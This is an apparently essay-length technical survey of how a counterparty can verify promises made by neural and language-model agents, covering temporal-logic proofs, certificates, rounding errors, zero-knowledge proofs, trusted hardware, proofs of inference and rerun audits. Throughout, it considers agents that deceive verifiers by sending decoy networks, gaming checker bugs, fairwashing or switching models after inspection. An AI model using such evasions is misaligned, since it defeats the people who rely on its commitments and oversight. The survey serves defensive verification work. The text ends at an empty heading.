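In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify several neural agents at once. Each agent sees part of the environment, may keep a memory, and chooses an action. The environment may respond in several ways, and a proof has to hold for all of them. A counterparty could use these possible responses to represent a third agent it knows nothing about.

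The properties are formulas of linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. In it, "whenever the goods arrive, I pay within three steps" becomes

always (delivered → paid within 3 steps).

"I will pay eventually" can also be written as a formula, though a promise without a deadline is worth less to a creditor. To refute it, the method searches for a path that returns to an earlier state before any payment, because the system could repeat that loop forever and the agent would never pay.

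Hosseini and colleagues tested their method on single-agent and multi-agent tasks from two standard collections of simulated environments. They report the first proofs of properties without a time limit for such systems. On time-limited properties, their method was up to ten times faster than earlier ones. The agents they tested are small controllers, much simpler than agents that negotiate in words.

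Strategic logics describe what a group of agents can bring about, whatever the others do. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) calls one of them, alternating-time temporal logic, the dominant specification language for multi-agent verification tools. Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues have studied games with chance events in which neural networks interpret what the agents observe and symbolic rules govern the rest. A counterparty could use such an analysis to learn how well it can protect itself if the other side turns hostile. But to learn whether a fixed network will keep a promise, the counterparty needs to know what the network does rather than what it could do.

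When properties have a fixed time limit, an algorithm can always decide them for the agents that Hosseini and colleagues consider, whose behaviour consists of straight-line pieces. Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable: as with a single recurrent network, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Bollig's proof for recurrent networks shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses a puzzle with tiles, each of which has one string of digits on top and another below:

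| | Tile A | Tile B | Tile C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 10 | 011 |
| Bottom | 101 | 00 | 11 |

The task is to lay tiles side by side, with repeats allowed, so that both rows read the same. Here the sequence A, C, B, C gives 101110011 in both rows. No algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether a solution exists, because a search that has found nothing might succeed with a longer sequence.

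A recurrent network can read a sequence of tiles and store two fractions, a and b, whose binary digits record the top and bottom rows so far. It can then compute p = (1 + a − b)/2 and output the score p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of ¼ only when a = b. Some sequence of inputs therefore makes the score reach ¼ if and only if the puzzle has a solution, meaning a sequence of tiles whose two rows match. An agent could break its promise at exactly that score, and no general method can determine whether this can ever happen.

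The argument works only if memory has unlimited precision, since every tile adds digits. Real hardware stores a fixed number of digits, so a real agent has finitely many states and the question is decidable in principle. This helps little in practice, because a memory of a hundred 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰⁰ possible states.

Undecidability doesn't prevent proofs about particular agents. The promise never to owe more than 100 dollars has no time limit, yet one line of arithmetic proves that the agent keeps it. A proof can take a lot of computation even when the promise has a time limit. Hosseini and colleagues give a small recurrent network whose output is always zero, but interval bounds on that output rise to 1, 2 and 3 over the first three steps. An exact method avoids these growing bounds, but the number of cases it may have to consider can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

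### From numbers to the things they stand for

A verifier works only on lists of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between these lists and the things they represent the embedding gap. For example, if a network receives 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", the exact property covers only those two values. But a long list of such either-or conditions makes verification much slower, so users often let the input take any value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a breach at 0.97, which doesn't correspond to any possible answer.

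For images, as for customers' messages, the set X is hard to describe. A promise to stop at every stop sign should cover every picture of a stop sign, but no formula picks out those pictures from all possible arrangements of pixels. Bollig says that if we had such a formula for telling dogs from cats, we would probably not need the network. The usual substitute is a small region around each picture in a collection, which leaves out every stop sign that looks different from those pictured.

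Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, show how to close the gap in a simple case. A car drives along a road whose edges are 3 units either side of the centre. A crosswind can change by up to 1 unit per step, and the position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25. The controller takes the latest sensor reading x and the previous one y, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, c(x, y). From the equations of motion it follows that

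next position = [c(x, y) + 2x − y] + change in wind + effect of sensor errors.

The wind contributes at most 1 and the sensor errors at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. To prove the promise, it is enough to show that the network always keeps the bracket between −1.25 and 1.25. The next position is then within 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 units of the centre, so a car that starts safely never leaves the road.

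However, the network doesn't receive the readings themselves. It receives them rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as (x + 4)/8. With a and b as the rescaled readings, the verifier has to rule out two kinds of breach:

16a − 8b + c ≤ 2.75 or 16a − 8b + c ≥ 5.25, for a and b from 0.09375 to 0.90625.

A reader could not tell from these inequalities that they describe a car on a road, and a mistake in one number would produce a valid proof of an irrelevant property. The complete argument needs proofs that the bound on the controller keeps the car on the road, that the rescaled inequalities express that bound, and that the network satisfies them. Daggitt and colleagues built a tool called Vehicle that derives the inequalities automatically from a readable specification.

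### Four promises put to the test

"I will never demand more than a fixed share" is the easiest of the four. The inputs are the size of the stock S and whatever else the agent knows, and the output is its demand d. For a share of 30%, the property is

d ≤ 0.3 × S for every input in X.

A promise to take no more than 30% of a stock can be written as d ≤ 0.3 × S, where d is the agent's demand and S is the current stock. This is linear, so a verifier can handle it if the network is small enough. But an agent that takes 30% of what is left in each of three rounds ends up with about 66% of the original stock. To prevent this, the property must require T + d ≤ 0.3 × (original stock), where T is the amount the agent has already taken. The stock figure must also be accurate. If the agent's records show a stock of 100 units when only 50 exist, a demand for 30 satisfies the property but takes 60% of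 the stock.

A promise not to pass on a secret has a surprisingly neat formal version. Let s be the secret and u everything else the network receives. The property is

f(u, s) = f(u, s′) for every u and every pair of secrets s and s′.

If changing the secret never changes the output, the output cannot reveal the secret, in plain words or in code, so the property can be written without defining what counts as a hint. Bollig's formula for fairness has the same form. It requires that a loan decision not change when only the applicant's gender or ethnicity changes.

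This property forbids any use of the secret, but an agent may need to use it. For example, a buyer may tell its broker the highest price it will pay, and the broker has to use this limit when it accepts or rejects offers. Each answer reveals something about the limit. If the limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, a seller who can make trial offers needs at most seven answers to find it. The parties would have to agree on which outputs may depend on the secret and how often, and a loose agreement could permit the leak it was meant to prevent. The property must also cover everything the agent emits, including the time it takes to reply, and every later conversation for as long as the secret stays in its memory.

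With "I will cooperate with anyone who cooperates with me", the difficulty depends on timing. If the promise refers to the previous round, the network needs an input r that is 1 when the other agent cooperated and 0 when it did not. The property is

score(cooperate) > score(defect) for every input with r = 1,

which is an ordinary bound on outputs. If both agents move at once, the other agent's choice is not yet available as an input, and the promise is as circular as FairBot's unless the agents use a shared test such as the one on z.

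Even the simple version leaves "cooperation" and "anyone" undefined. Something must decide whether a delivery that arrived a day late counts as cooperation, and the proof takes that decision as given. The network can recognise other agents only by the names or keys they present, so an agent that promises to cooperate with every newcomer will cooperate again with a cheat that returns under a new name.

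The promise "I will negotiate in good faith" concerns how an agent's messages depend on its private valuations and the messages it receives, but no accepted property specifies that relationship. Parts of the promise can be written as provable properties when offers are numbers in a fixed format. A buyer can promise never to lower an offer (oₜ₊₁ ≥ oₜ), to answer within two rounds, and to honour any offer the seller accepts. But a buyer can meet all three conditions without intending to reach a deal. For example, a buyer that starts at 50 dollars and raises its offer by a cent each round needs 5,000 rounds to reach 100 dollars.

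Further conditions, such as a minimum concession, could rule out this tactic, but they would also forbid an honest buyer from stopping at its limit. Good faith depends on why an agent makes an offer, and the same offer can be sincere or a way of wasting time. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* uses software to check each message from negotiating language models against definite rules as it is sent, without trying to prove anything about all possible negotiations.

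### The dispute over specification

A wider dispute about AI safety is also mainly about whether formulas can capture what people care about. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose safety guarantees for AI systems that rely on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The car example has all three on a tiny scale.

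Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model. For instance, the proof about the car does not cover a gust that changes the wind by 1.5 units.

Both sides accept that guarantees hold only relative to a model. They disagree about whether anyone can build good enough models of the situations that matter most. The ARCH competition has since produced some evidence for Dickson's side. In a single-pendulum benchmark, three tools modelled the controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved the property. The fourth, immrax, modelled the same controller as updating continuously and found a violation. If this detail can change the result for a pendulum,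 models of economies or living organisms will be very hard to trust. Progress has also been slow. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the set of problems that the tools could settle hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

The objection is weaker for many promises between agents. "I will send the payment order" concerns only the agent's own output, so proving it needs no model of the world, whereas proving "The money will reach you by Friday" needs a model of banks, networks and holidays. A counterparty can often ask for the first kind of promise and bear the remaining risk itself or insure against it. The two agents can also agree that an entry in a particular payment ledger counts as payment, so they don't have to model what happens outside that ledger.

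## Whether the counterparty can check the proof

Even if the agents have agreed on a property that captures the promise, the counterparty has only the committing agent's word that a verifier proved it. The agent could have invented the result, verified an easier property, or used a verifier with a known bug. If the verifier had reported a counterexample, the counterparty could check it by running the network on that input, but a verdict of "proved" alone provides no similar test.

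The counterparty could run a verifier itself if it has the weights and enough computing time. Two minutes per property is enough for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. But this doesn't protect the counterparty against bugs in the verifier. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) points out that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each run to about 20,000 lines of code, and a dishonest agent could choose a network that triggers a bug in one of them.

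Some verifiers therefore produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues note that only the checker still needs to be correct, so the counterparty can ignore how the verifier works.

### What a certificate contains

In the shared-stock example, the network outputs a demand of d = z + 1 − 2·ReLU(z) units, where z = x₁ − x₂, and the agent has promised that d will never exceed 1.2. A verifier can prove this bound by splitting on the sign of z.

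1. Where z ≥ 0, ReLU(z) equals z, so d + z = 1. A breach would need d > 1.2. Adding z ≥ 0 to this gives d + z > 1.2, which contradicts d + z = 1.
2. Where z ≤ 0, ReLU(z) equals 0, so d − z = 1. A breach would again need d > 1.2. Adding −z ≥ 0 gives d − z > 1.2, which contradicts d − z = 1.

The certificate consists of the split and, for each case, the factors by which to multiply the conditions before adding them. Here every factor is 1. The checker confirms that the two cases cover all inputs, multiplies and adds the conditions in each case, and confirms that the result is a contradiction. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the factors.

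Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that if a set of linear conditions cannot all hold at once, multiplying them by suitable factors and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 > 0.2. When branch and bound has split a problem into many cases, the certificate is a tree with one list of these factors at the end of each branch. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this method. If the factors at the end of one branch are wrong, another solver can supply a new proof for that branch without changing the rest of the tree.

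Real certificates also contain lemmas, which are bounds the verifier worked out along the way. For instance, if the output of a ReLU is at most 5, so is its input. This step uses the bend in the ReLU, so a weighted sum cannot justify it, and the checker needs a separate rule.

Some promises need no split. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the property

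ReLU(x₁ − ¾) + ReLU(x₂ − ¾) ≤ ½.

CROWN's upper bounds on the ReLUs are the lines x₁/4 and x₂/4, so the sum is at most ¼ + ¼ = ½. Every number in this certificate is a fraction, so a checker can verify it without rounding.

### How large the proofs grow

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) measured the certificates that the verifier Marabou produces. They also shortened the certificates by tracing which lemmas each contradiction depends on and deleting the others. The table shows averages for four of their six benchmarks. A step is one list of factors.

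| Networks | Steps, before and after trimming | Time to verify, untrimmed | Time to check, before and after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 s | 66 s → 8 s |
| Safety certificates | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 s | 14 s → 3 s |
| Image classifier | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 s | 1,633 s → 266 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 → 10,119 | 15 s | 6 s → 1 s |

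For the image classifier, checking an untrimmed proof took longer than finding it. Trimming fixed this but made verification 2 to 24% slower on these benchmarks. This is convenient because the committing agent, which runs the verification, does the extra work and the counterparty saves time.

Memory was also a problem. Without trimming, 57 of the 180 collision-avoidance problems used up the 16 gigabytes available, even though the networks have only 300 ReLUs each. The simplest form of trimming eliminated these failures and raised the number of finished proofs from 82 to 107, although 29 problems then hit the five-hour time limit.

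Duong and colleagues make certificates smaller by leaving out the factors. Their format records only the tree of cases, and their checker solves each case from scratch. They adapted α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to write proofs in this format and tested the checker on 400 true properties of 16 networks with up to 1.7 million parameters. With 1,000 seconds for each problem, NeuralSAT and the new checker together finished 363, while Marabou and its own checker finished 70. The two verifiers also differ in speed, so the checkers don't account for the whole gap.

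Solvers for logic problems such as 3-SAT attach hints to each step of a proof, and *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking a proof with these hints can now be faster than solving the problem. Similar methods may help with neural networks, but probably not in every case. If every true promise had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

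### Who checks the checker

Duong and colleagues' checker has about 800 lines of code, few enough for a person to read. However, it calls Gurobi, a large commercial optimisation program, to solve the cases, so the counterparty must also trust Gurobi. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against errors in any one.

A stronger approach is to prove that the checker is correct. Marabou's original checker was ordinary software that rounded its results. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, which let them prove the checker sound. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs line by line. Tools such as α,β-CROWN can supply certificates, but TorchLean accepts each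 one only after Lean has checked it against a precise definition of the network.

Proof assistants have bugs too. In 2026 Tristan Stérin used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for them and found seven ways to make Rocq, a widely used proof assistant, accept a proof of a false statement. Developers fixed bugs in Rocq and Lean as a result.

Leo de Moura, who created Lean, answers this worry by pointing out that people can check the same Lean proof with several separate programs, written in different languages and running on different hardware. A dishonest agent would then need one false proof that fools all of them. If it had a one in 50 chance of fooling each of two checkers, and their bugs were unrelated, its chance of fooling both would be one in 2,500. That is below the one in 1,500 chance of a faulty check that the counterparty can accept when L is 1,000. The calculation fails if the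 programmers of both checkers misunderstood the same rule.

### Rounding

Even a correct certificate may not hold for the network as it runs, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. The result of a rounded sum depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real machines keep more digits, but a network adds up thousands of numbers, and different processors may add them in different orders.

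At VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers for the first time found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore report two sets of results. Under the strict rule, a counterexample counts only if it breaks the property on the organisers' machine. Under the tolerant rule, it also counts if it misses by no more than a millionth. The table counts the wrong answers on the regular benchmarks, including any reported breaches that lacked a valid counterexample.

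| Tool | Properties proved (strict rule) | Wrong answers, strict rule | Wrong answers, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 5 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 55 | 437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 0 | 19 |

SobolBox only samples inputs and doesn't claim to be sound. Under the tolerant rule, each of the other tools lost exactly as many proofs as it gained wrong answers, so all the additional errors were verdicts of "proved". NeuralSAT lost 12 of its 1,382 proofs this way, or about one in 115.

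How much a small numerical discrepancy matters depends on the promise. If an agent demands 1.2000001 units instead of 1.2, nobody is noticeably worse off. But if an agent chooses between paying and not paying by which action scores higher, a difference of a millionth can change its choice.

A clean record in the competition is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) explains that if no tool finds a counterexample, the organisers assume the property is true. A mistaken proof can then go unnoticed. Two benchmarks in the 2025 round avoid this problem because their designers knew the answers in advance. In SoundnessBench, every property is false and the counterexamples are hard to find, so a verdict of "proved" probably means the tool has a bug. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles, half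 of them solvable, into networks by a construction like the one behind the NP-completeness proof.

Troxell and colleagues build difficult properties that are certainly true. One of their methods begins with the function

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

which equals t for every x between a and b. Whatever network comes next therefore receives a constant input and gives a constant output, however large it is. Any breach that a verifier reports must be an error. Their tests of five leading verifiers revealed several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming bug.

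Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly may give no guarantee about the network in use. They built networks whose proved properties failed in deployment, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They designed these networks to mislead, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks fail. But a counterparty has to consider that the other side may have done the same.

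One remedy is to prove slightly more than the agent promised. If rounding can change a demand by at most 0.001, then a proof in exact arithmetic that d never exceeds 1.199 is enough for a promise of at most 1.2. Someone must establish that rounding limit for every machine the agent might use, and Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees for rounded networks take much more computation. Somani's proofs about his quotation-mark circuit concern exact fractions, but he had a simpler safeguard. The circuit has to handle only a fixed list of prompts, so he also ran the actual software on every one. An agent can't test every input when its promise covers a continuous range.

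### Proofs about a hidden network

An ordinary certificate doesn't help an owner who wants to keep the weights secret, because the checker needs the network's equations. The owner may have good reasons for secrecy, since weights can be commercially valuable, can reveal information about the training data, and make it easier for others to find inputs that cause mistakes.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) combines this technique with CROWN in a system called PANDA, which works in four steps.

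1. Both parties agree on the network's architecture, the range of inputs and the bound that the outputs should obey.
2. The owner runs CROWN privately and records all the intermediate bounds.
3. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights and the bounds. This is a piece of data that conceals them but prevents the owner from substituting others later. (Unlike the commitments in the trust game, it fixes numbers rather than future behaviour.)
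4. The owner proves that each bound follows correctly from the weights and the earlier bounds.

Step 4 takes little computation because the proof doesn't have to repeat the search for good bounds. For a ReLU, it only has to show that the upper line meets the function at both ends of the neuron's range, and that the lower line passes through the origin with a slope of 0 or 1. The ReLU bends upwards, so a line that meets it at both ends lies above it in between. For smooth S-shaped functions, checking four points is enough.

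The largest network they tested had 2.9 million parameters and classified handwritten digits. On a single processor core, a 17-megabyte proof took 226 seconds to produce and just under 10 seconds to check. CROWN alone takes 0.44 seconds for the same network, so the owner does about 500 times as much computation and the counterparty about 20 times as much. For the small sentence classifiers from VNN-COMP, a proof took 20 to 23 seconds to produce and less than one second to check. For simplicity, the researchers used versions of the cryptography that do not guarantee secrecy. They estimate that the full versions would increase the owner's work by only a small constant factor.

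Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA only on local robustness, but it can prove any linear bound on the outputs over a box of inputs, which includes the payment promise. Its main weakness is that it doesn't split problems into cases, so it will miss many proofs that β-CROWN would find. The standard version also allows only slopes of 0 and 1, neither of which is enough to prove the shared-stock promise. Zhong and colleagues say it can be extended to any slope in between, which would be enough.

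PANDA also converts the network's numbers to whole numbers, and only experiments support the assumption that this does no harm. Azkaban, a rival system from 2026, proves that its rounding is safe, but its proofs are larger and take longer to produce. SecureCROWN, another recent system, can hide the counterparty's question as well as the owner's weights. But it assumes that the owner follows the protocol honestly, and a counterparty that could rely on this would have less need for a proof.

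Some properties can be proved for much larger networks. *FairZK* (2025) proved a bound on the unfairness of a hidden model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It calculates this bound from the weights and a few summary figures about the inputs, without following ranges of inputs through the network. According to Zhong and colleagues, such bounds are weaker. This method would not prove a promise to pay every invoice up to 100 dollars, because that requires a bound on the network's output for those particular invoices.

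## Whether the verified network is the one that acts

A counterparty may have a valid proof that a network pays for all delivered goods and still not be paid, because the committing agent can use a different network when the invoice arrives. Work on programs that read each other's code usually avoids this problem by assuming that each program sees the other's real code. In practice, the counterparty would receive a file from the committing agent, which has the most to gain from sending a decoy, and inspecting that file wouldn't reveal whether it matches the network the agent actually uses.

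### Publishing a hash

The easiest precaution is for the committing agent to publish a hash of its weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a good modern hash function. The counterparty hashes the file that the verifier checked and compares the result with the published hash. At a gigabyte per second, this takes about a minute for a model with 32 billion parameters of two bytes each.

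Many systems hash the file in pieces, then hash the results in pairs until a single string, the Merkle root, remains. The owner can then show that a piece belongs to the file by revealing that piece and a few hashes. For a file of a million pieces, 20 hashes are enough.

A hash commitment has a very small trusted base, but it only fixes the contents of a file. The owner can publish the hash of one network while running another. Ruling this out requires a way to connect the hash to the computation that produces the agent's actions.

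### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. A counterparty could use one as follows.

1. The processor loads the agent's software into the protected area and computes a hash of it.
2. The software checks that the weights match the published hash, and creates a secret key for signing the agent's messages.
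3. The processor signs a report that contains the software's hash and the public half of the new key.
4. The counterparty traces the processor's signature back to the manufacturer, checks the hash, and from then on accepts only messages signed with the agent's key.

Large models also need graphics processors, which must produce their own reports. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this protection slows a machine with Intel and NVIDIA chips. With good settings, language models ran about 1 to 3% slower. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four graphics processors, while badly chosen settings caused slowdowns of 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), cites similar slowdowns of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters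 and almost none for one with 70 billion.

Attestation therefore adds little overhead even for large models, but it requires trusting many more components than a hash does. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) lists Intel's hardware supply chain and firmware, and AMD's security processor and key distribution system. Any of these could contain undiscovered flaws.

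According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the designers of this hardware meant it to withstand attacks by software, not by somebody who can open the machine. That known weakness matters more here because the committing agent's owner may well be able to open it. In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets through a device placed between the memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to a basic feature of the memory encryption and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that TEE.fail can obtain a key on which Intel's attestation depends. An owner with such a key could run any software and still produce a valid report. The same paper describes how its researchers extracted the root secret of an older AMD chip using software alone.

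The obvious remedy for physical attacks is to put the machine where its owner can't reach it. For agreements between states, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. Two trading agents could use a cloud company that neither owner controls, which would add that company to the trusted base.

### Proofs that a network produced an output

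A proof of inference shows that a particular output came from the committed weights and a particular input. It covers a single run, whereas PANDA's proofs bound a hidden network's outputs over a range of inputs. Most of the work is proving large sums, since every entry in a matrix product is a sum. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier confirm such a sum without adding up its terms.

Suppose the terms are the values of g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, with x and y each 0 or 1. These values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, and the prover claims that they add up to 11.

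1. The prover adds the terms for y = 0 and y = 1, leaves x open, and sends the result, 2 + 7x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where the line has the value 37. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 37, and sends 11 + 15y. The values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 11 and 26, which add up to 37.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, where this line has the value 71. It checks that g(5, 4) = 1 + 10 + 60 = 71.

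A prover that falsely claimed 12 would have to send a wrong line in step 1. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so a random x almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim, which the last step exposes. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. In a real system, the last value depends on the weights and on numbers inside the network. The prover commits to these in advance and proves that the value agrees with the commitment. For functions that are not sums, such as softmax, the proof uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

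Checking a proof is quick, but the prover has to account for every intermediate number. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion committed numbers for a 16,384-token text and a 32-billion-parameter model. Specialised arithmetic adds to the prover's work, because AI chips are built for low-precision calculations and proofs need exact ones. The table compares four systems, using figures from Solberg and from Xia, Xu and Wang's *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

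| System | Parameters | Tokens per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | One A100 graphics processor |
| DeepProve (2026) | 124 million | 2.9 | A server without graphics processors |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | One H100 graphics processor |

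The systems differ in what they prove. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including any random choices. FlashProve, which Anthropic built, processes windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof confirms only the token that follows the window. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. Solberg puts the price of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable is unsuitable for secret weights, which would leak after about 20,000 proofs, whereas FlashProve hides the weights.

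The trusted base consists only of cryptographic assumptions and the software that checks the proof, so no chip maker has to be trusted. These systems also handle far larger networks than property verifiers do. The largest network in VNN-COMP had 138 million parameters, and the properties checked for it covered only changes to single images. For large models, proving which network acted is now much easier than proving how it will behave.

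Methods that need less computation check only part of the network's run. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of layers and reports one run with a model of 70 billion parameters. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the server commits to the value of every neuron. The client picks an output neuron at random and recalculates it from the neurons that feed into it, then picks one of those and repeats the check until it reaches the input. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. However, the security argument applies to a server whose model behaves substantially differently from the promised one, while a dishonest agent might need a model that differs on only a single invoice.

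### Why the same network gives different answers

Running the same network twice doesn't always give the same output. Rounding errors vary with the type of processor and with how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a model with 235 billion parameters. The model always chose the highest-scoring token, yet it produced 80 different outputs. *IMMACULATE* (2026) explains that a tiny numerical error can change one token, after which the rest of the text may diverge completely.

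A proof of inference needs a function with exactly one correct output for each input, so Sable replaces the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. On ordinary text, the replacement for one model predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The replacements for two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A proof about the original's behaviour may not hold for the replacement, so the counterparty should ask for a proof about the whole-number version. Because that version gives the same result on every machine, rounding also can't make the network in use behave differently from the one in the proof.

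*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead leaves the provider's ordinary software unchanged. This is more convenient for the provider, but proving can be slow. One proof for a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

### Rerunning a sample of outputs

An auditor that has the weights can check some of the agent's outputs by regenerating them. Karvonen and colleagues have both sides use the same random seed so that this check works despite rounding. To choose a token, a language model gives each candidate a score, adds a random number to it, and picks the candidate with the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, so the auditor can reproduce them.

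Suppose the auditor's scores are 2.0 for "pay" and 1.5 for "refuse". Adding the random numbers 0.3 and 0.9 gives totals of 2.3 and 2.4, so the agent should have refused. If it paid, rounding might explain the gap of 0.1, but would hardly explain a gap of 3. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average on machines known to run the verified network correctly. The auditor can process a finished text in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

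Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, differences between types of processor made the smallest changes undetectable.

Agents can also send compressed records of the network's internal values, which reveal after two tokens if the network itself was compressed to 4 bits. But these records show only that the network processed a text. An agent could write "refuse" itself, run the correct network over that text, and send a perfect record.

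The agent must not know which outputs the auditor will check. Anchuri and colleagues call it fairwashing when a provider shows auditors an unbiased model but gives its users a biased one. *VeriLLM* (2025) guards against such switching by drawing the points to check only after the machines have committed to their results, and by making test requests look the same as real ones.

Reruns are good at catching a provider that always uses a cheaper model, but much less useful against an agent that switches networks once, in the deal that matters. An auditor that checks one deal in 100 will probably miss the switch. A breach in the trust game gains the agent 2, so the penalty would have to exceed 200 to deter it, even if every check were conclusive.

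A single check may not be conclusive either, because "pay" and "refuse" are each only one token. But if a property proof shows that "pay" always wins by more than rounding could change, and the agent always picks the token with the highest score without adding random numbers, one wrong answer exposes the switch. Karvonen and colleagues also note that special software can make results identical on a fixed type of machine, so the auditor can look for an exact match.

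### What can change after the inspection

In the trust game, the counterparty must decide whether to ship before the committing agent decides whether to pay. Proofs of inference and reruns cover outputs that already exist, so they come too late for the counterparty's decision. An agent that means to cheat will take the goods and send no proof. Attestation can come earlier, but it shows which software is running at that moment, not what will be running when payment is due.

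| What the owner does after the inspection | Excluded by a hash of the weights? | Excluded by attestation? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains or replaces the weights | Only if something checks the hash before each use | Yes, while the attested software runs |
| Changes the prompt or tools | No | Only if the attested software fixes them |
| Plants something in the agent's memory | No | Only if the attested software prevents it |
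| Switches the agent off and uses another | No | No |
| Sends a second agent to do what the first promised not to do | No | No |

The same weights can behave very differently with different prompts or tools. Song points out that customers of a commercial language model can't tell which hidden prompt the provider uses. Attestation can cover the prompt if the prompt is part of the software that the processor hashes at the start. Memory is harder to fix in advance, since an agent that learns from a negotiation has to store new information. A property proof can treat memory as an input instead. If it proves that the network pays for delivered goods whatever its memory contains, the owner gains nothing by tampering with the memory.

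No inspection of the agent can rule out the last two changes. Ruling them out requires an arrangement that lets only the verified network make the promised decision and that the owner can't undo while the promise is in force. For a payment, the owner could deposit the money in an account that releases it only on messages signed with the attested agent's key. Switching the agent off would then leave the money stuck, so the arrangement also needs a default, such as paying the seller if no decision arrives within a week.

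Promises not to do something are harder to make binding. Suppose an agent promises not to bid more than 100 dollars in an auction. The agent could keep its promise while its owner enters a second agent that bids 150. The auction house can prevent this if it admits only one bidder per owner and can tell who owns each agent. But if an agent promises not to publish a secret and its owner has a copy, the owner could publish it from any computer they can use. Harack and colleagues treat the added difficulty of proving a negative as a general problem in verifying AI agreements.

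### Is a verified network enough?

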